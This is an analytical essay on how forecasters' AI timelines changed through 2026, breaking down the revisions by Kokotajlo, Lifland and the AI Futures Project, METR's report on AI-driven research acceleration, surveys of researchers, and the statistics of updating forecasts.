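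Patel also cited METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against the fear in 2025 that progress would soon slow. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

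### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, still has a median of 2040 for full automation. He disagrees with Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Paul Christiano mainly over whether AI could keep accelerating research with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Such an intelligence explosion would require AI to become many orders of magnitude more efficient with the same resources before the gains ran out. As he told Patel, he does not think the evidence justifies high confidence in this, and he gives it a 10% to 20% chance within three years.

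METR's finding does not refute Erdil's view, because Anthropic's compute was growing while its research sped up. The doubled pace therefore does not show how long the feedback would last if compute stopped growing. Wiblin offers some support for Erdil's caution by pointing out that Anthropic's research team had grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress. This suggests that extra researchers, human or artificial, may achieve much less without extra chips.

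Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and that robots will fold laundry at about human speed, so he is not sceptical about AI's abilities in general. In late 2023 he thought AI was 40 years from being able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs (about 2063). If full automation is at least as demanding as that, his median has since moved earlier by more than 20 years.

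Others also think the November 2026 reaction went too far. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) cites a September essay in which Ramez Naam argued that no such explosion was imminent. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were updating late, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

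The events of 2026 could not settle the concern about compute, because forecasters expect the limit to matter only from about 2028 to 2032. But there were some early signs of scarcity. By July, the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, and Greenblatt pointed to memory shortages.

A limit on compute growth delays a forecast more when the milestone is further away. Suppose that from the start of 2026 training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, and that from 2030 compute grows only 1.5-fold. A milestone four orders of magnitude away arrives in late 2029, before the slowdown begins. One six orders away arrives a year later than it otherwise would, and one eight orders away more than two years later. The same limit can therefore add years to Erdil's median without changing Kokotajlo's.

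## Repeated updates of one model during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, and each time it kept most of the equations it had introduced the previous December. With the equations largely fixed, the effect of a single input is easier to estimate than it was when the project replaced its whole model. These were the medians for the Automated Coder (AC):

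| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth of time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more ways to set the training requirement |
| November 2026 | End of 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 at the latest | METR's report on Anthropic |

The November entries are upper limits, based on the forecasters' shared view that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. An SAR also has to automate coding, so their AC medians can't be later than 2027. Lifland's median must therefore have moved earlier by at least two years in under three months.

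### April: a faster trend and a lower threshold

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon data and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland. Kokotajlo alone lowered the 80%-reliability horizon that an AC would need from three years of work to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

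The forecasters had three reasons for the shorter doubling time: METR's new version of the data showed a steeper trend than the old one, the latest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had analysed the older data points further. Only the second was news about AI. In the New York Fed's nowcast tables, the first would count as a data correction and the third as a re-estimated parameter. Opus 4.6 also affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, as a point on the trend and as the reason for a lower threshold. Using it twice is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, but if he lowered the threshold because of the horizon itself, he counted the same evidence twice.

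The project did not publish how many months each input contributed, but a simple calculation gives a first estimate. Suppose the best model has an 80% time horizon of one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and the horizon grows exponentially:

| | AC needs 3 years | AC needs 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| Doubling every 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

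The lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by about nine months at the old doubling time or six at the new one. The shorter doubling time brings it forward by 19 months at the old threshold or 16 at the new one. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be applied, the shorter doubling time accounts for about 70% of the total change.

The 25-month total is too large, however, because Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half. Each doubling is worth fewer months in the AI Futures Model than in the table, because the model includes an accelerating trend and a research speedup.

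### What separated the two forecasters

A better estimate comes from an exchange in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, where a reader asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed. Lifland answered by changing Kokotajlo's inputs to his own, one after the other, in median-parameter runs:

| Run | Date of AC | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median inputs | June 2028 | |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 | 4 months |
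| Required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 | 14 months |
| All of Lifland's median inputs | November 2029 | −1 month |

These two inputs account for the whole gap between the runs. Each input's share of the gap depends on which was changed first. The doubling time's share would probably have been larger if Lifland had changed it last, because it would have slowed more doublings.

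Lifland's runs can also be used to divide Kokotajlo's April revision roughly between its inputs. In those runs, changing the doubling time by half a month moved the forecast by four months, so cutting it by a month and a half should bring the forecast forward by about a year. Raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years takes seven doublings and added 14 months, or two months per doubling. The doublings just above one year should take somewhat longer than those near 125, so removing 1.6 of them probably saves four or five months. The total is 16 or 17 months, close to the actual revision, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the doubling time. That share agrees with the simple calculation, but it leaves little of the revision to be explained by any effect of the new data on the starting horizon.

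Lifland is also a natural comparison because he did not lower his threshold. His median moved by about 20 months, at least as far as Kokotajlo's, even though he cut the doubling time by less. The same evidence about the trend moves a forecaster with a higher threshold further, because reaching that threshold takes more doublings. Going from one hour to Lifland's 125 years takes 18 doublings, while going to Kokotajlo's three years takes fewer than 13. Under plain exponential growth, cutting a month from each doubling brings Lifland's date forward by 18 months, and cutting a month and a half from each brings Kokotajlo's forward by 19. This comparison therefore doesn't show that Kokotajlo's lower threshold had no effect.

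Lifland's and Kokotajlo's thresholds differ so much partly because they disagree about what an AC has to do. Lifland thought that Kokotajlo accepted a lower success rate and counted fewer hours for projects on which many people work in parallel. Kokotajlo also argued that an AC needs to handle only tasks long enough for it to keep improving faster than its tasks get longer. Lifland said he did not fully understand this argument. METR's measurements cannot settle any of these points, so more data on time horizons would not necessarily make the two forecasts more similar.

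In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own medians were about two years apart, roughly seven months more than the gap between the model runs. Lifland attributed the extra seven months mainly to intuition. Recent progress in coding agents seemed to Kokotajlo to lead to an AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while an AC seemed further off to Lifland.

### August: three ways to set the requirement

By August the project had lost some of its confidence in time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend would accelerate. They kept the method but added two others. All three serve the same purpose, which is to find the effective compute at which an AC arrives:

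- **Time horizon.** This is the original method, based on METR's trend.
- **Coding uplift.** The forecaster estimates how much AI speeds up programmers today and how fast that speedup is growing. These two figures fix the part of the model that divides coding between people and AI, and the model then gives the level at which AI can do all of it.
- **Revenue.** The forecaster guesses how much the leading AI company will be earning when it first has an AC, and extends the relationship between revenue and capability.

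The revenue method measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow and assumed a rate of five to seven times a year. If an AC required a hundredfold increase in revenue, that increase would take two years at tenfold annual growth and 2.4 to 2.9 years at the slower rates. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers, so it can change even when AI capabilities don't.

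The forecasters each weighted the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo then took the model's date and moved it one month earlier. Brendan Halstead, publishing his first forecast with the project, gave a median of January 2029. He thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

The project described its timelines as only slightly shorter. That is a fair description of Lifland's, which moved about five months earlier. But Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier, which cut the time remaining as of mid-August by about a third, from 22 months to 15.

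A small net change can also result from larger changes that offset each other. In the same update, the AI Futures Project corrected an approximation that had made the model's dates too early by treating the current pace of progress as if it involved no help from AI. That correction moved the dates later, while the new condition of no deliberate slowdown could only move them earlier. The project did not publish the effect of each change, so readers cannot tell from the medians how much the new methods moved the forecast.

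Earlier in the year, a reader had asked whether data from 2026 would reduce the uncertainty. The reply on the AI Futures Project's blog was that it should on average, and that confidence would probably rise if timelines got shorter or stayed the same. Lifland's range narrowed only slightly. His 90th percentile for the AC moved from 2085 in December to 2070 in August, when Kokotajlo's was April 2030.

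### The uplift calculation

The project also published a simpler version of the uplift method that anyone can work through by hand. It assumes that the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

months to AC = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1)]

D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's coding uplift and U_AC is the uplift at which an AC arrives. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months for D, 2× for U_now and 20× for U_AC. With these values, the part of the uplift above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August, the AC arrives in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date partly because its doublings get shorter as the AC approaches.

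Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Changed input | Doublings | Wait | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 2 months | 4.25 | 8 months | April 2027 |
| AC at 32×, as in the full model | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 4× today | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
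| Uplift of 1.04× today | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The forecast depends least on the uplift at which the AC arrives. This is the method's main advantage over using time horizons, where Kokotajlo's and Lifland's thresholds differed 125-fold.

The doubling time is harder to establish. The rise from 1.25 to 4 in Anthropic's staff surveys means the part above 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. But the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. The forecasters therefore replaced that survey's date with the later date at which the trend would have reached the same capability, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

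The project argued that employees' exaggeration would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration was growing. That is true if they always overstate the part of the uplift above 1 by the same factor. However, the result depends heavily on the small first figure, for September 2025. If the true uplift then was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be 4.9 months instead of 3.5. Exaggeration also affects the starting point. If today's true uplift is 1.5 instead of 2, the AC arrives one doubling, or five months, later.

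### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the AC, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, a precaution that makes it less likely he steered the methods toward the same answer. Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs, so agreement among his dates is weaker evidence. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

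The three methods would not be independent even if every guess were honest. They set the requirement differently but share the same projection of effective compute, so if that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. They also draw on many of the same events, since a strong new model from Anthropic raises time horizons, uplift and revenue together.

As a rough calculation, suppose the date from each of the three methods has a standard error of 24 months. The average of the three dates would have a standard error of 14 months if the errors were independent, but about 21 months if they had a correlation of 0.7, which is hardly better than a single method. The agreement gives some protection against mistakes that affect only one method, such as a badly chosen horizon threshold, but none against mistakes in the shared parts of the model.

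### Grading progress against *AI 2027*

The project also checked events against its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. In February they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%.

The scenario has full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication. Dividing 21 months by the pace gives a date:

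| Pace | Full coding automation |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the date for a 65% pace to mid-2028. The August post gave mid-2027 for a 75% pace. That date is close to the result of simple division, so it seems not to include the correction for slower growth.

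The estimated pace depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and averaged those, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered the grouped figure a better guide. Using 65% rather than 84% changes the date by about seven months, as much as Kokotajlo's median moved between April and August.

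Progress relative to the scenario's predictions varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the project's original published graph, which contained an error.

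Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from changes in the grading. In August the project dropped its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and SWE-bench Verified had been one of the slowest of those. The project kept public awareness of AI, which it called its biggest error but which has little bearing on how soon AI can automate coding.

Kokotajlo counted the comparison as further support for his date, but it overlaps with the other methods because its measures include time horizons, uplift and revenue. It adds some information, mainly about compute and about whether events are happening in the expected order. The record on events was mixed. The project thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter on coding automation had been accurate, but the scenario also described China consolidating its AI companies by the middle of the year, which had not happened.

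### November: an observation the model had nearly ruled out

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by then. Three methods had agreed, but they all shared the part of the model where this large surprise occurred.

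According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which gives the estimated speedup of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Both inputs are uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the 1.9 falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. With the same 80%, the estimated speedup from AI would be only about 1.3.

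The forecasters turned the observation into a date by filtering the model's simulations, without changing the model or its inputs. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the median date was later because the speedup was growing more slowly in the runs that met both conditions.

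Filtering is a sound way to learn from an observation if the model is right. But when the model gave that observation less than a 4% chance, there is reason to doubt the model, and the runs that remain after filtering are those with unusual inputs. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Filtering also does not identify which input changed, so this revision, unlike the April one, cannot be broken down into the number of months each input contributed.

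Simpler methods gave later dates. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the labour uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. Including the filtered model's, the dates spanned more than a year. The forecasters still settled on 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

When the project reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in its model, progress reached 1.7 times its historical rate in about April 2027, so the November estimate put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, AI's effect on research had been one of the measures furthest behind schedule. Such a large swing in three months probably reflects both poor measurement of the effect before METR's report and a real acceleration.

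Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also give researchers more compute for smaller tests. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, it would account for a speedup of about 1.45x. Readers cannot settle this from the public version of METR's report because of Anthropic's redactions.

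Others doubt that benchmark results describe real work well enough to forecast from. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. That gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's April pace if growth is exponential. It might delay a forecast by less, because a forecaster can allow for it by setting a higher threshold. Lifland's threshold of 125 years allows for a much larger gap than Kokotajlo's threshold of one year. But Naam found that the gap had widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than the extrapolated ones, and a higher threshold alone would not correct the forecast.

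## Dated forecast records and repeated surveys

The AI Futures Project's forecasters could explain part of their 2026 revisions by rerunning a published model. For most earlier changes, the only record is a date and perhaps a sentence of explanation. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project collected Kokotajlo's medians for AGI back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021. Both forecasters' medians moved most before either had published a model with adjustable inputs, so nobody can rerun a model to work out how much each input contributed to those moves.

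### Kokotajlo's medians

| When | Median | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | A 30% chance by 2040; no reason |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | A 40% chance by 2040; no reason |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030; no reason |
| August 2021 | 2029 | No reason |
| December 2022 | 2027 | A new job at OpenAI, but no argument |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work |
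| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt after a conversation |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Events moving more slowly than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The new AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mainly faster growth of time horizons |
| November 2026 | Probably near the start of 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The last two dates are approximate. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that their medians for TED-AI, the project's definition of AGI, had moved earlier by about a year and a half. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

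The project inferred the medians for 2018 and early 2020 from Kokotajlo's answers on the forecasting site Metaculus, where he raised his probability of AGI arriving by 2040 from 30% to 40%. The resulting shift in the median depends on the assumed shape of the forecast. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived, the medians are about 2060 and 2047. If the cumulative probability rises by the same amount each year, they are about 2054 and 2045. The apparent 20-year shift could therefore be as small as nine years.

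The move to 2030 is better established. A 40% chance by 2040 puts the median after 2040, so Kokotajlo's date moved at least a decade earlier during 2020. A point of no return could come before AGI, but Kokotajlo later gave 2029 as his AI timelines median for August 2021, which suggests his AGI date had moved almost as far.

The record is also vague about the move to 2027. The project links it to Kokotajlo joining OpenAI in late 2022, but quotes him saying that he joined early that year with a median of 2029. In December 2022 he said only that his timelines had "shortened somewhat". The 2027 figure comes from later remarks. His median then stayed at 2027 for about two years. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that *AI 2027* had roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

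Even a reason recorded at the time can be incomplete. In February 2025, Kokotajlo named the benchmark argument as the main reason for moving to 2028, then added that he probably found it convincing because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". His explanation gives some support for attributing the change to either the benchmark argument or news about AI.

### The spreadsheet exercise

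Kokotajlo gave his 2050 figure before Cotra's draft report came out and his 2030 figure afterward. Years later, in an online argument about how useful the report was, he recalled replacing each parameter in its spreadsheet with a value he thought was better and getting a median of about 2030.

In other comments, Kokotajlo had said that the training requirement should be substantially lower and might fall faster than Cotra projected. But he did not list the values he changed, and very different combinations lead to 2030. On the growth schedule described earlier, which closes a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in about 2047, effective compute rises by only six orders of magnitude by 2030. To reach 2030 by changing only the requirement, he would have had to lower it a millionfold. If algorithms improved threefold a year without limit, lowering it about 250-fold would have been enough.

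A critic objected that a forecaster whose method can produce either 2030 or 2050 probably starts with an intuition and then looks for parameters that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he admitted that the change was hard to attribute exactly. He also agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. His recollection is reasonable evidence that Cotra's framework influenced him. A saved copy of the spreadsheet would show how many years each change contributed, but not whether the date or the parameters came first.

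### Lifland's medians

| When | Median | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to Holden Karnofsky's estimate; a belief that AI attracts people who expect early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Surprisingly fast progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and perhaps Cotra's 2022 revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
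| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model; high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model, adjusted toward a later date |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model, with adjustments |
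| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth of time horizons |
| November 2026 | Probably near the start of 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median 29 years earlier. He attributed ten of those years to benchmark results and four to the timelines model and RE-Bench, though those four cannot be assigned to a single input of the model. He no longer confidently remembers the reason for the other 15 years, just over half of the change.

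Forecasters who spend time with people who expect AGI soon may have good reason to revise their forecasts if those people know something they don't. They may also be responding to social pressure, which Cotra worried about in 2022. Lifland's record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. His median was 31 years later than Kokotajlo's in 2021 and only three years later in April 2025, and the gap narrowed entirely because Lifland moved his median earlier.

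The gap between the two forecasts then stopped closing. A reader of the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues pointed out that the ratio between the years remaining in each forecast had been growing. Lifland thought the ratio exaggerated the practical difference, since medians one day and ten days away would call for much the same actions. But he agreed that the disagreement was somewhat concerning.

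Small changes in such records may not reflect any new evidence. Commenting on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After rechecking the numbers, they wrote that they were close to Lifland on both main milestones and that their views weren't "that stable on reflection". The project's graph also adds some noise because it treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. Lifland's forecasts of "2035" in November 2025 and "January 2035" two months later therefore appear as a half-year shift, though the forecast may not have changed.

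### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveying thousands of people reduces the effect of one person's changing mood but introduces other problems. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The organisers originally published 2059 for the 2022 survey, and small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060, a correction as large as the whole change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

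From 2022 to 2023, the date for a 10% chance moved two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date moved 13 years earlier. But the 10% date moved slightly more in proportion to the time remaining, which fell by 43%, from seven years to four, compared with just over a third for the 50% date.

The respondents had also changed. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2022 survey invited authors from two major conferences and got 738 responses, while the 2023 survey covered six publication venues and got 2,778. Such a change can move the combined date even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one group of researchers gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2050, another gives 30%, and the average rises by one percentage point with each later year. If the groups are the same size, the average is 45% for 2050 and reaches 50% in 2055, which is the median date. If the more confident group becomes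 twice as large as the other, the average for 2050 rises to 50%, and the median moves five years earlier, to 2050.

In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a later survey that reached more of them would report an earlier date. But the change in respondents probably does not explain the full 13-year shift, because forecasts for many separate milestones also moved substantially earlier in 2023. AI Impacts found similar answers on extinction risk from the wider pool, which is reassuring about the sample but is little evidence about dates.

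A change in wording could also shift the dates, since two forms of the 2023 question gave dates 17 years apart. AI Impacts guards against this by keeping the questions almost identical from year to year and assigning the different forms at random. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so fitting and combining their curves requires judgement. Applying one method to every year's answers makes the changes more comparable, but the dates still depend on the method used.

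None of these surveys shows how much of the change came from respondents revising their beliefs about compute, algorithms or what AI needs to be able to do. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is an obvious possible cause, but it could have changed any of these beliefs.

### Asking the same people again

Surveying the same people twice removes the effect of changing respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year delay was not statistically significant, probably because the group was small. Newly contacted researchers gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, close to the 2016 result. The comparison suggests that a small panel can show a large revision by chance.

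The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a larger panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

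Those dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median respondent in each group gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% date moves from 2050 to the late 2050s, if their probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Comparing the published 2050 date with an unconditional forecast would therefore show a revision of seven or eight years that came only from the assumption.

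The institute introduced the AGI question in that wave, so the answers are a starting point and not a revision. The question it repeated concerned AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. These were the average answers from people who took part both in summer 2025 and in spring 2026:

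| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The averages therefore don't show a good deal of the movement in both directions. The panel is better evidence than the researcher surveys that people changed their minds, but participants who expect a higher impact might not expect AGI any sooner. They might just think the same technology will matter more.

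### Metaculus and public forecasters

A Metaculus question has fixed wording, so its forecasts are easier to compare over time than a collection of public remarks. But people can join at any time, and others stop updating. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that a crowd's date can change solely because different people are forecasting.

Time passing without AGI can also move the date. In 2025, the Metaculus date for strong AGI moved 28 months later. If the crowd thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, 12 of those months would have come from a year passing without it. The other 16 would have needed another cause, such as disappointing results or a change in who was forecasting.

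The visualization follows individuals who had given at least two AGI forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, as did the Metaculus crowd. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, moved his earlier that year. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

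The author had to group the forecasts into four dates, estimate some of the uncertainty ranges and accept loosely similar definitions of AGI. FutureSearch, which hosts an updated version, acknowledges that the shared definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely. Choosing people who publish revisions also leaves out those who saw the same news and kept their forecasts. The chart is useful for seeing when public forecasters changed direction, but not for estimating what share of all forecasters did.

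### Whether revisions should be predictable

If a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects to say 40% next year, the two beliefs conflict. The forecaster already thinks that next year's evidence will on average favour an earlier date, and should raise the probability now. For a fixed event:

probability today = Σ (chance of seeing evidence e) × (probability after seeing e)

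The right-hand side is the average of the forecaster's possible future probabilities, so the expected revision is zero. The direction of the next move can still be predictable if the possible moves differ in size. For example, a 30% forecast might have a 90% chance of rising to 32% and a 10% chance of falling to 12%, so it will probably rise even though the average is still 30%.

A coherent forecaster can also revise a forecast in the same direction several times in a row. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be following a fast trend or a slow one. Each new model has a two-thirds chance of looking impressive if the trend is fast and a one-third chance if it is slow. Four impressive models in a row raise the probability of the fast trend from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. After the first model, the forecaster thinks another rise is slightly more likely than a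 fall, but a fall would be larger (17 percentage points instead of 13), so the expected change is zero.

The rule applies to probabilities, not directly to medians, so medians that keep moving later could reflect only the passage of time. If they keep moving earlier, there must be another cause, such as new evidence, a corrected mistake or a changed milestone.

By this test, the two forecasters' records are not very suspicious. Kokotajlo's first four recorded moves were all toward earlier dates, as were Lifland's first five. If each move were equally likely to go either way, the chance of them all going in the same direction, earlier or later, would be one in eight for Kokotajlo and one in 16 for Lifland. Multiplying these chances would overstate the evidence, because the two runs overlap and both forecasters were reacting to many of the same events.

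The visualization's author accepts that revisions should not be predictable, yet treats other people's past revisions as a reason to revise now. This would be sensible if those revisions reflected evidence the author had not yet considered. Extrapolating their direction has a poor record. The trend of 2023 and 2024 did not continue in 2025, and the 2025 trend did not continue in early 2026. The April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

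The size of the revisions is another test of whether a forecaster is overreacting. A coherent forecaster who gives an event probability p should expect the squares of all later changes, until the outcome is known, to add up to p × (1 − p). Greenblatt's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and then to 26%. The expected total starting from 25% is 0.19, and the squares of these two changes add up to about 0.02. Changes of this size are no sign of overreaction, even though the second reversed the first.

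Forecasts with known outcomes give stronger evidence of a predictable error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
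| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd partly blames his errors on uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it. This hedge was reasonable in early 2025, and would have led to upward revisions if the fast trend continued and downward ones if it stopped. He thinks he also gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration, which is closer to a mistake he could have corrected in advance.

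Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their misses were not all independent, since faster progress in AI affects benchmarks, revenue and mathematics together. The revisions of November 2026 are not necessarily independent evidence either, because Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic. If ten forecasters move their timelines earlier after reading the same report, they add ten opinions about its importance without adding new evidence about AI.
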